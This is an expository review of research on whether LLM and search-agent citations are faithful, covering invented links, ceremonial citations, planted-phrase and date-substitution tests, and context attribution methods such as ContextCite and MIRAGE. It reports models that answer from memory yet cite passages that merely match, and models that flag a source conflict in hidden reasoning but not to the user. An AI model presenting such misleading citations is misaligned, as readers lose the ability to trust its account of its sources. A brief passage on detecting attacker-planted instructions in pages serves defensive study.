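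Readers can't tell an invented address from a real one without clicking on it, and even a dead link may point to a page that once existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed those with no saved copy as invented. Across ten models and agents, mostly from 2025 or earlier, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were probably invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of the links classed as invented may have been real.

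If the search record lists every page the search returned, a cited address missing from the list is suspicious. Strauss and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o wrote some such addresses from memory. Rao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since none of the dead links from two search versions of the model had ever been archived. This fault is relatively easy to fix. When they gave three newer models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%, although the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses.

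Checking whether a real page supports the claim takes more work, because the reader has to open and read it. Titles and addresses are little help, since most unsupported citations in tests by Onweller and colleagues led to pages on the right topic. In an answer to the German broadcaster ARD, Perplexity wrote that ARD's news programme *Tagesschau* "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited page from the programme contained no such description. Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

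In another case, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not, but a page that doesn't mention a subject can't support a denial.

A cited page can support a statement and still be wrong. The citation then passes the "according to" test, and the reader may need another source or some knowledge of the publisher to find the error. Perplexity, for example, based part of an answer about Tesla's unpopularity on a satirical column without telling the reader it was satire.

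A publisher's name can be misleading. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes how NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, audited seven chatbots. Of 168 answers about elections, 48% cited at least one partisan site designed to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. A reader who took these sites for local papers would probably trust them too much, though the sites aren't necessarily wrong.

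### What a supported claim establishes

If the cited page supports a claim, the reader can use the page to check it. Whether the page supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true, as one experiment by Gao and colleagues shows. They had ChatGPT answer questions without any documents, then attached the most similar Wikipedia passage to each sentence. These answers contained 38% of the expected facts, nearly as many as the 40% in answers written from retrieved passages. But the attached passages supported only 27% of the sentences, compared with 74% for the answers written from retrieved passages.

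Many of the unsupported sentences may well have been true, but readers could not confirm them from the citations. For the 27%, a reader could confirm the sentence by reading a 100-word passage, even though ChatGPT had never seen that passage when it wrote the sentence.

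## Whether the cited page produced the statement

Gao and colleagues attached passages to answers that ChatGPT had already written. Some of the passages supported sentences they had played no part in producing. Checking that a cited page supports a claim therefore can't establish that the page produced it, which is the third premise of the case for transparency.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

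Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the model retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for a failure in which the model answers from parametric memory, then finds and cites a document that seems to support the answer, perhaps just by matching words. In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany. One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, the output is the same whether the answer came from the document or from memory. If it cites the nightlife document, the citation doesn't support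 the answer, and a careful reader can catch the mistake.

Wallat and colleagues consider any system unfaithful by design when it searches for its citations after writing the answer, even if the model read other documents first. Faithfulness is uncertain when the model adds the citations itself, with the documents in its context.

A year earlier, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) had made a similar distinction in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, because two research fields were using "attribution" to mean different things. Corroborative attribution finds sources that back a statement. It depends only on the texts, so if a different model wrote the same sentence, the same sources would corroborate it. Contributive attribution finds the sources that influenced a particular model, by comparing what the model wrote with what it would have written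 without each source.

Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. On one measure that Worledge and colleagues propose, a source contributed to that answer if the answer without it would have been "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would have been "3,475,000 metres", which means the same thing. They defined contributive attribution for documents in the training data, and suggested in an appendix that it could be extended to documents in the context.

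A faithful citation has to be both corroborative and contributive. Some users need both kinds of information, such as the lawyer Worledge and colleagues describe, who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer needs corroborating sources to confirm that the contract follows local law, and contributing sources to check whether the model borrowed clauses from another state's contracts.

### When the model already knows the answer

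In the Berlin example, removing the document or the model's memory can't show which one the model relied on, because each was enough to produce the answer. Without the document, the model would still have answered "Berlin", and without the memory, it could have read the answer in the document. Judged this way, neither contributed anything. The model may well have relied on both, for instance if the document made an already likely answer slightly more likely.

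Whether the cited page produced the statement doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany. People often cite a reference book for a fact they learned at school, and the book still supports the fact. The source matters more to someone trying to correct an error, because replacing the page may not help if the error came from the model's parametric memory. A model that starts from its own answer and searches for pages that support it may also ignore pages that disagree, so a supporting citation is weaker evidence that it took the other pages into account.

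Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract, so they propose testable conditions that any faithful citation should meet. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or get it from another source, such as a different document or its own memory. If someone adds irrelevant material to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

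### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested the condition about irrelevant material. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters (weights) that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and adds citations.
2. The researchers pick a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a document that the model did not cite for that phrase.
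3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

If the citation moves to an unrelated text that ends with a bare phrase, Wallat and colleagues infer that the model is matching words rather than citing the source of its answer, because the phrase alone is not evidence for anything.

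The citation moved in 12% of cases when the researchers added the phrase to a randomly chosen document, in 57% when the document was relevant but uncited, and in 55% when the model had cited the document for something else. The 12% is 116 of 936 cases. The researchers had prepared 1,344 cases but counted only those in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. They acknowledged testing only one model. They also assumed that the added phrase did not change how the model arrived at its answer, which they could not verify without examining its internal workings.

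Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model with about 7 billion parameters. In one case, they asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

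### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Khan and Bhuyan's main improvement was a control. The model might have cited the altered document even without the added phrase, so they subtracted the rate at which this happened:

attributable rate = P(cites the document | phrase added) − P(cites the document | no phrase added)

For a document that was relevant but uncited, the second term is zero by design. Without the four extra words, the context is exactly what it was the first time. The model always chose the most probable next word, so it would write the same answer again, and the researchers had picked the document because that answer did not cite it for the claim. These are the results for documents of this kind:

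| Question set | Claims tested | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (real search queries) | 371 | 52 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 319 | 29 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 433 | 64 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth (web text, longer answers) | 864 | 25 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The paper also gives a combined rate of 10.7%, but the counts in the table add up to 170 of 1,987 claims, or 8.6%. The separate rates are more informative because they differ so much. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether RAGTruth's rate is lower because of its web text or its longer answers.

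Swapping in a new document might attract a citation by itself, so the control used randomly chosen documents. These attracted a citation in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control made the greatest difference for documents that the model had already cited for another claim. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim they had taken the added phrase from, the citation moved in 11% to 20% of cases. When they counted citations anywhere in the answer, the altered document appeared 79% to 90% of the time, which could be mistaken for evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. They had chosen these documents because the answer already cited them, so the rate was 100% with nothing added. Adding the phrase lowered it by 10 to 21 percentage points.

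This doesn't necessarily discredit the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for documents of the same kind, since they describe counting only citations for the chosen phrase. The control also doesn't explain why their 57% for relevant but uncited documents is so much higher than Khan and Bhuyan's rates. The two studies used different models and chose phrases differently, and the models produced their citations in different ways. Command R+ first predicted which documents to cite, then wrote the answer without citations, and finally wrote it again with them. Qwen wrote the answer and the citations together.

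### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model tries many answers and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the final answer correct. If learning to answer from search results also taught a model to credit the right source, the agents' citations should have moved less often than Qwen's.

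The agents did not do significantly better than Qwen on any of the four question sets. On NQ, Qwen's rate was 14.0% and the agents' rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%. The only statistically significant difference in the twelve comparisons was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than Qwen, with a rate of 5.9% compared with 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan point out that none of the rewards depended on the citations, so an agent could cite the wrong passage without losing reward.

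The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points. A change that large would have halved the rate on NQ, but the study could easily have missed a smaller improvement. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also switched off the agents' searches and gave every model the same five passages, although the agents had learned to work by searching repeatedly. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for Qwen, perhaps because Search-R1 would normally have run another search. The study therefore doesn't show whether the agents cite more faithfully when they choose their own pages.

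### Why a moved citation need not mean an answer from memory

Khan and Bhuyan conclude from their results that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions answered from Wikipedia. However, their test measures only how often a planted phrase can make the model cite a different passage. In the Joker example, the model may have read Ledger's name in the passage about him, and the first citation may have been faithful. The change in citation showed that the model's choice of citation depended on wording, but not that the answer came from memory.

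A model could take its answer from one passage but cite another because the words match. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for such a mechanism inside a model. The planting test can also miss post-rationalisation. A model that answers "Berlin" from memory and is good at recognising which document supports an answer would keep citing the document that names the capital, no matter what testers added to the document about nightlife.

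Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation. Their instructions told the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and the altered passage did contain the words of the claim, so a model that cited it might have been following the instructions. They could have checked a sample of the cases to see how often this interpretation fits, but did not. They also always placed the phrase at the end of the passage, so its position may have had some effect.

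They suggest using the test in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows a planted phrase. This would take few resources and would probably make citations harder to manipulate. But a model could avoid every penalty by answering from memory and citing whichever passage best supports the answer.

### Changing a date in the documents

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether claims in a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from memory, rather than testing the citations. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They labelled the claim as coming from the context if the model now gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded answers that gave neither number and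 most of those that gave both.

In one case, the researchers changed the passages to say that the film *Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still dated it to 1977 and cited three passages. In another, they changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967. The same model wrote that Apple had released it on "June 29, 1967", taking the false year from the text it cited.

They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one model from Meta, Llama 3.1, on questions that have short factual answers but need some explanation:

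| Model | Claims labelled as memory | Share | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
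| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The last two columns, which may matter most to readers, show that the models cited a source for nearly all their claims, whether the label was memory or context. The exceptions were the two smallest models, which often left out citations altogether. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a citation about where a claim came from. In the test, a reader could have caught the claims from memory because the researchers had removed the number from every passage. In ordinary use, the passage would probably agree with the model's memory, so the citation would look fine.

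The largest Qwen model sometimes gave the false answer from the context but questioned it, which the test had not allowed for. Asked when the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In about a quarter of its answers, it gave the false number, mentioned the true one and objected to the source. Abbas and colleagues counted these 140 answers as coming from the context. Without them, the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%. Three people also labelled a sample of the model's answers. Their majority verdict differed from the automatic label in 20 of 116 cases, and in 18 of those they chose memory where the label was context.

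An earlier version of the test had a more serious flaw, because it changed the number in the body of each passage but not in the title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text, so a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. The researchers found this flaw when people's blind judgements disagreed with the labels in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. They then changed the titles too and excluded numbers that appeared in the question. The rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

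The test covers only claims with a number that also appears in the passages. About 70% of answers in the main question set had such a claim, but only 17% and 22% did in two others. In those two sets, the researchers found only four and three claims from memory. They discarded 19% to 24% of cases because the answer contained neither number, and they can't tell whether those answers relied on memory more or less often than the rest.

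### Resisting an edit is different from ignoring a page

The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date, which was 18 to 40 years by default. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of claims labelled as memory rose from 4.6% when they moved the date by two to five years to 8.2% at the default distance and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the shares were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%.

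The model wrote its original answer before anyone chose a false date, so the choice can't affect where that answer came from. The test must therefore also measure something else. Abbas and colleagues recognise this and say the rate is better described as "resistance to contradicting evidence". A model that rejects an impossible date is using good judgement. They consider the smallest change to the date the best guide to provenance, since it is harder to reject as implausible.

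Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had found the same pattern earlier in *ClashEval*. They altered facts in documents by various amounts and found that models followed a document less often the further its value was from the truth. Two of their examples show that a model can reject an altered value and still use the page. Without a document, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave Kharkiv as the birthplace of a man named Ivan Rybovalov. Given a text in which the researchers had changed his real birthplace, Simferopol, to "Simpsonsopolis", it answered "Simferopol". Asked who had partnered the tennis player Whitney Jones at a 2007 tournament, it named the wrong player without a document, but correctly answered "Sandy Gumulya" when given one that named "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

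GPT-4o almost certainly used the altered text to get both answers, working out the original either from the silly name or from other clues. Yet under the rule that Abbas and colleagues used, both answers would count as memory because the model returned the original value. Altered years are harder to trace back to the original than joke names, but other dates in a passage may reveal the answer. Six of the 35 claims that they labelled as memory for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model are puzzling, because each gave a number that the model had not produced when asked without any documents.

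Wallat and colleagues' condition allows for the possibility that a faithful model will keep its statement when someone changes the cited document, because it falls back on memory. Suppose a model remembers that a film came out in 1977 but relies on a document that gives the same date. If it later sees a document that gives 1952, it might reject that date and answer 1977 from memory. Its first answer would still have come from the document.

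If the answer changes when the passage does, that doesn't prove the model relied on the original passage either. The same Qwen model could produce the right number without documents for 220 of the claims, but in 191 of these cases it gave the false number once the researchers had changed the passages. This shows that documents can easily override what the model knows. It also makes it more plausible that the model had relied on the original passages, but the model may treat a passage differently when it contradicts what the model already knows.

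### Entailment checking as a test of origin

An easier way to find claims from memory would be to reuse the entailment checkers that already score support. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support scores could pick out these claims. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a random claim from memory gets a lower support score than a random claim from the context. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the six models, their main checker's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55, and three other checkers did little better.

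They argue that no checker could do this well, because a model that answers from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. The passage then supports the claim, so there is nothing for the checker to detect. This argument is strong for ordinary documents. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the document that names the capital, even a perfect checker would give the same verdict whether the answer came from the document or from memory.

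But it can't explain the result of this experiment, in which the passages did not agree with the claims from memory. The researchers ran the checker on only the passages that the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had cited. None of the 35 passages cited for claims from memory contained the number in the claim, while 96.5% of those cited for claims from the context did. A checker that compared the numbers correctly would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. This one scored 0.53, and gave the unsupported claims a higher average score than the supported ones (0.33 against 0.21). The experiment found that these checkers often fail to detect a changed number. That is a serious weakness in a tool for checking citations, but a better checker might not have this weakness.

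A fairer test of the argument would run the checkers on the original answers and the unedited passages, and use the edited versions only to label the claims. If the argument is right, even a very good checker should then score close to 0.5. Abbas and colleagues also compared ten methods of telling the two kinds of claim apart, but none was accurate enough for warning readers.

### Newer and larger models

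The two 2026 studies of citations used only open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their rates may not apply to the leading commercial systems. Within the Qwen family, the share of claims that came from memory generally rose with model size, but the evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models. Llama had a higher share than a Qwen model nearly twice its size, so other differences between models also affect the share.

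Experiments on newer models suggest that they often follow a document even when they could answer correctly without it. In one test in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), researchers told a model that it had previously given a certain answer, then showed it a document that contradicted that answer. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time, but did so less often in other versions of the test, which set up the conflict differently.

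In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose questions on health, psychology and economics that all five models usually answered correctly, and wrote documents arguing for a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases. Across this test and two older ones, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict.

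Neither study measured how often a citation misstated the origin of a claim. Inferring a low rate of post-rationalisation from them would be risky, because a document that argues for a false answer is more persuasive than a passage with one altered number. The studies do show that a faithful citation can accompany a false claim that the model could have corrected. When Luo and colleagues gave the models more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, where a reader is least likely to spot the error without help.

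In the multiple-choice test, Gemini and the two open models also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Chat apps often hide this reasoning by default, so a user might see a citation that correctly identifies the source of a claim but not the model's note that the source appeared to be wrong.

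## Measuring which passage influenced the answer

Changing a date in the documents can reveal where a claim came from, but this works only if the claim contains such a number, and the model has to write a new answer each time. Context attribution methods keep the original answer and estimate how much each passage in the context influenced it. They should be most useful when a model has misread a page. A search for text that supports the mistaken claim will find nothing, but measuring influence should lead to the passage the model misread.

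### Leaving out one passage

The simplest method removes one passage and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. The model doesn't write anything new. A program gives it the question, the remaining passages and the original answer, and records the probability of each word given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer R, and the score of passage i is the drop:

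score(i) = p(R | all passages) − p(R | all passages except i)

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithms of these probabilities. It can also score a single sentence of the answer by holding the earlier sentences fixed, but this can hide some of a passage's influence. If an answer gives the same year twice, the model can copy the second mention from the first, even after the program has removed the passage that supplied the year.

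The method runs the model once with each passage removed and once with the full context, so a context of 98 sentences takes 99 runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists several shortcuts, such as reusing earlier computation or substituting a smaller model. The method requires the text of the context and the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed answer, but not the model's weights.

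### Fitting a simple model to many deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed ContextCite, which removes many passages at once. For each run it keeps or drops every source at random, where a source is usually a sentence, and records the probability p of the original answer. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each v is 1 if the run kept that source and 0 if it did not. The weights w are the attribution scores, and b is a constant. The left-hand side maps probabilities from the range 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so that a sum of weights can fit them better. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources.

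In one example, ContextCite used only 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences about Antarctica. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. Across three tasks and two small open models, ContextCite with 32 runs did at least as well as the alternatives. One alternative, adding up the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each earlier word, worked nearly as well on one model but poorly on the other.

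ContextCite can also help detect instructions that an attacker has planted in a page to control the answer. It ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This helps with debugging, since few users would read a whole page closely enough to notice such text.

### Comparing the model with and without its context

A cheaper comparison needs only two runs, one with the whole context and one without it. At each position in the answer, the model gives a probability to every word it could write next. If P is the set of probabilities with the context and Q the set without it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

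KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w))

The sum covers every possible word w. The result is zero if the context changes nothing, and large if it makes the model favour words that were unlikely before. The comparison shows which words of the answer depend on the context, but not which passage they depend on.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, find the passage by removing one sentence at a time. Their method, ARC-JSD, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetrical relative of KL that always lies between 0 and 1 bit, and adds it up over the words r₁, r₂ and so on of the answer:

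score(i) = Σⱼ JSD(P(rⱼ | all sentences), P(rⱼ | all sentences except i))

ARC-JSD is a leave-one-out method that takes into account all the words the model might have written, not just the ones it did write. For the answer "A mosquito has two wings", it identified a sentence saying that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", and the word "two" contributed most to the score.

### Looking inside the model

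MIRAGE, a method from Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, begins with the two-run comparison and selects the words with an unusually high KL divergence. For each selected word y, it finds the word y′ that the model would have preferred without the context. It then calculates how sensitive the choice between them is to each word c in the context:

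score(c) = size of the gradient of [p(y) − p(y′)] with respect to c

The gradient shows how much the difference in probability would change if the numbers that represent c inside the model changed slightly. MIRAGE then cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring words. In one example, the model wrote "smaller" where it would otherwise have written "PC", and MIRAGE traced this to the word "few" in the first document. Calculating the gradients requires the model's weights and, for each selected word, a backward pass (a run through the network in reverse).

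In a second stage, Li and colleagues look inside the model. To find which parts of the network respond to the most influential sentence, they convert the outputs of individual components into word probabilities and measure how these change when they remove that sentence. When they damped five of these components in certain cases, the share of answers that contradicted evidence in the context fell from 13.4% to 8.2%. Damping five random components reduced it only to 12.7%.

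| Method | Runs for one answer | Access needed besides the context |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out each passage | One per passage, plus one | Probability of a fixed answer |
| ContextCite | Usually 32 to 256 | Probability of a fixed answer |
| With and without the context | Two | Probabilities of possible words |
| ARC-JSD | One per sentence, plus one | Probabilities of possible words |
| MIRAGE | Two, plus a backward pass per selected word | Model weights |

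People outside the companies generally can't use any of these methods on commercial search products. The companies have the full text in the context and the model's probabilities, but the search record leaves out most of that text, and Abbas and colleagues note that the leading closed models don't expose the probabilities that such comparisons need.

These methods are also difficult to evaluate. Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with people's judgements of which documents supported an answer, and the two agreed in up to 86.7% of cases on average across five languages. Li and colleagues counted how often ARC-JSD chose the sentence that a dataset marked as evidence, and report an average improvement of about 10.7% over other methods. But these labels record which text supports an answer, not which text influenced it, so a method would score lower for correctly identifying a page that the model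 had misread.

In one example, a model wrote that entering a code on the keypad could prevent false alarms, and cited a document that said only that the code could stop the siren. An entailment checker accepted the citation, while MIRAGE found no influential document. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document does not support the claim. But the model may well have taken the keypad and the code from that document and misunderstood it, in which case MIRAGE missed the influence it was meant to detect.

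### Two pages with the same fact

Search engines often return several pages that contain the same fact. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.98 when the context includes pages A and B, 0.97 with either page alone, and 0.30 with neither. Leaving out either page lowers the probability by only 0.01, so each appears almost irrelevant, although the answer is unlikely when both are missing.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, avoids this by averaging each page's contribution over every order in which the pages could be added. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.97, a gain of 0.67. If A comes second, it adds only 0.01. The average is (0.67 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.34. Page B also gets 0.34, and together they account for the full rise of 0.68. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) recommends Shapley values for sharing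 royalties because leaving one out could give nothing to two copyright owners with nearly identical material.

Now suppose the model already assigns the answer a probability of 0.95 without either page. Each page's leave-one-out score is still 0.01, but its Shapley value falls to (0.02 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.015.

| Score for each page | Answer at 0.30 without the pages | Answer at 0.95 without the pages |
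|---|---|---|
| Leaving one out | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shapley value | 0.34 | 0.015 |
| ContextCite's formula, without its penalty | 2.37 | 0.47 |

The last row comes from fitting the formula to all four combinations of pages. Its scores are on the stretched scale, so only the comparison between the two columns matters. Like the Shapley value, ContextCite divides the credit between the pages and distinguishes the two situations. But its formula adds up separate effects, so it can't fully represent two pages that can each replace the other. In the first situation, it predicts a probability of 0.53 with neither page, but the true figure is 0.30.

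The Shapley value avoids this difficulty, but calculating it exactly requires running the model once for every combination of pages, which is four runs for two pages and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes it as feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) requires much less computation, but it starts from scores for how well each source supports the answer's key points, so it assigns credit for support rather than for influence on the model.

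ARC-JSD can also fail when facts are repeated. Li and colleagues suggest marking an answer as "low-evidence" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, reasoning that the model must have answered from memory or received irrelevant passages. Suppose A and B are single sentences, the answer is a single word, and removing either sentence lowers the word's probability from 0.98 to 0.97. This is a divergence of less than 0.001 bits if all other words count as one outcome. The answer would be marked low-evidence even though it depends heavily on the two sentences together. An additional test with the whole context removed would expose the mistake.

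*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in real documents. It used questions about long reports, in which a chart's figures may reappear in the text or the summary. In the main test sample, 19.5% of questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the place marked as its source. In a larger sample, the figure for financial reports was 54%. In another dataset, where a retriever had selected the passages for relevance, an unmarked passage could supply a required fact by itself in 28% of questions. Web search also selects for relevance, so it may well produce similar repetition.

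The researchers then covered up the marked source and asked four models the questions again. Between 76% and 94% of the correct answers to questions with repeated facts stayed correct. When the researchers covered every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. So for 41% to 56% of these answers, removing only the marked source would have wrongly suggested that the fact in the document didn't matter. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model. ContextCite's scores followed the pattern in the worked example. A passage with copies elsewhere received about a third of the usual score, and all the copies together received roughly the full amount.

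Removing every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but Yuan and colleagues point out that it can't show which copy the model read. The Shapley value can't show this either. The 0.34 for each page is a fair division of credit, and it would be the same if the model had taken the answer entirely from A. If the answer cites only A, these scores can't confirm or refute the citation.

### When the same knowledge is in the weights

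A passage's influence is harder to measure when the model already knows the answer, because deleting the passage does not delete what the model learned in training. To study this, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, further trained three open models on a collection of texts about computer security. They then asked the models questions with six passages in the context, three from that collection and three from texts they had kept out of the training.

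After the extra training, ContextCite and two other methods based on the answer's probability tended to give passages lower scores. Trinh and colleagues regard this as unfaithful, since a passage that contributes to an answer should still count when the model also knows the fact. But the lower score is correct as a measure of how much the answer would change without the passage. It doesn't show that the model didn't read the passage, or that the passage is poor evidence.

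The researchers also adapted four methods to predict which passages came from the training texts. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their labels showed whether the models had been trained on a passage, not whether a model used memory or the passage for a particular answer. The test therefore shows that attribution scores can't identify text the models were trained on, which is a related but different task from finding where a claim came from.

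### Ten methods on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues directly compared how well ten methods distinguish claims that came from memory from those that came from the context. They had already labelled the claims using their substitution test, which changed a number in the passages. They then scored each method on the original answers using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| What the method measures | Number of methods | Mean AUROC over six models |
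|---|---|---|
| Effect of the whole context on the disputed word | 2 | 0.79 |
| Effect of the whole context on the sentence | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of individual passages | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim (entailment checker) | 1 | 0.51 |
| Margin between memory and retrieved evidence (TrustMargin) | 1 | 0.46 |

Focusing on the disputed word helps because only one word in a sentence of a dozen, such as a year, may carry the fact, and averaging over the others weakens the signal. The methods that score individual passages do worse, probably in part because of repeated facts. The researchers built their own versions of the ten methods, but they also ran the published ContextCite on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where its AUROC was 0.507.

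The model's confidence in the disputed word was a better indicator of where the word came from when measured without the passages in the context. For the same Qwen model, confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 without the passages, and a related measure of uncertainty reached 0.78. With the passages, confidence revealed almost nothing about the source, with an AUROC of 0.50. When a page states the year, the model is confident in that year even if it wouldn't have been without the page. The best methods work because one of their two runs measures the model's confidence without the page.

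That measures what the model knew, which is different from whether it answered from memory, since a model that knows a fact may still take it from a document. Of the 220 claims that the 7-billion-parameter model could have got right without documents, 13.2% had the memory label, compared with 2.9% of the 205 that it couldn't. Prior knowledge therefore makes an answer from memory more likely, but far from certain. Among the 220 known claims, where a detector is most needed, the AUROC was only 0.651.

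Even 0.79 may overstate how well the best methods detect provenance, because the labels partly depend on whether the model resisted a false number. A model is more likely to resist when it is confident of the true number, so some of the score could come from predicting resistance.

A practical detector would also have to find the disputed word for itself. When Abbas and colleagues had it check every suitable number in an answer, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. It ranked the disputed number first in 51% of answers, compared with 26% by chance.

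They tested only the model's output probabilities, so its internal activations might still contain better information. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tests probes, small classifiers that label an answer as coming from memory or from the context. When either source alone was sufficient for the answer, the probes attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Nobody knows the true origin of those answers, so the figure is hard to check. The probes also did worse when the researchers placed the answer word for word in an unrelated passage, which suggests the probes rely partly on matching text.

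### When a warning is worth giving

A search product could use a detector to warn readers that a claim may have come from memory despite its citation. Whether this helps depends on the detector's precision, the share of its warnings that are right. Let p be the precision, and let c be the cost of missing a claim from memory relative to the cost of a false alarm, which counts as 1. A correct warning saves c and a false one costs 1, so the expected gain from a warning is:

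gain = p · c − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

The gain is positive only if p > 1/(1 + c). More than half of the warnings must be right if the two errors are equally bad, and more than a quarter if a miss is three times as bad as a false warning.

The highest precision Abbas and colleagues found for any model was 0.45, so out of 100 warnings, 45 would be right and 55 wrong. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, that is a net loss of 10. If a miss is three times as bad, the same warnings prevent 135 units of harm and cause 55, a net gain of 80. In their tests, with misses weighted three times as heavily as false alarms, the warnings reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for the largest Qwen model but brought no improvement for three of the other five models.

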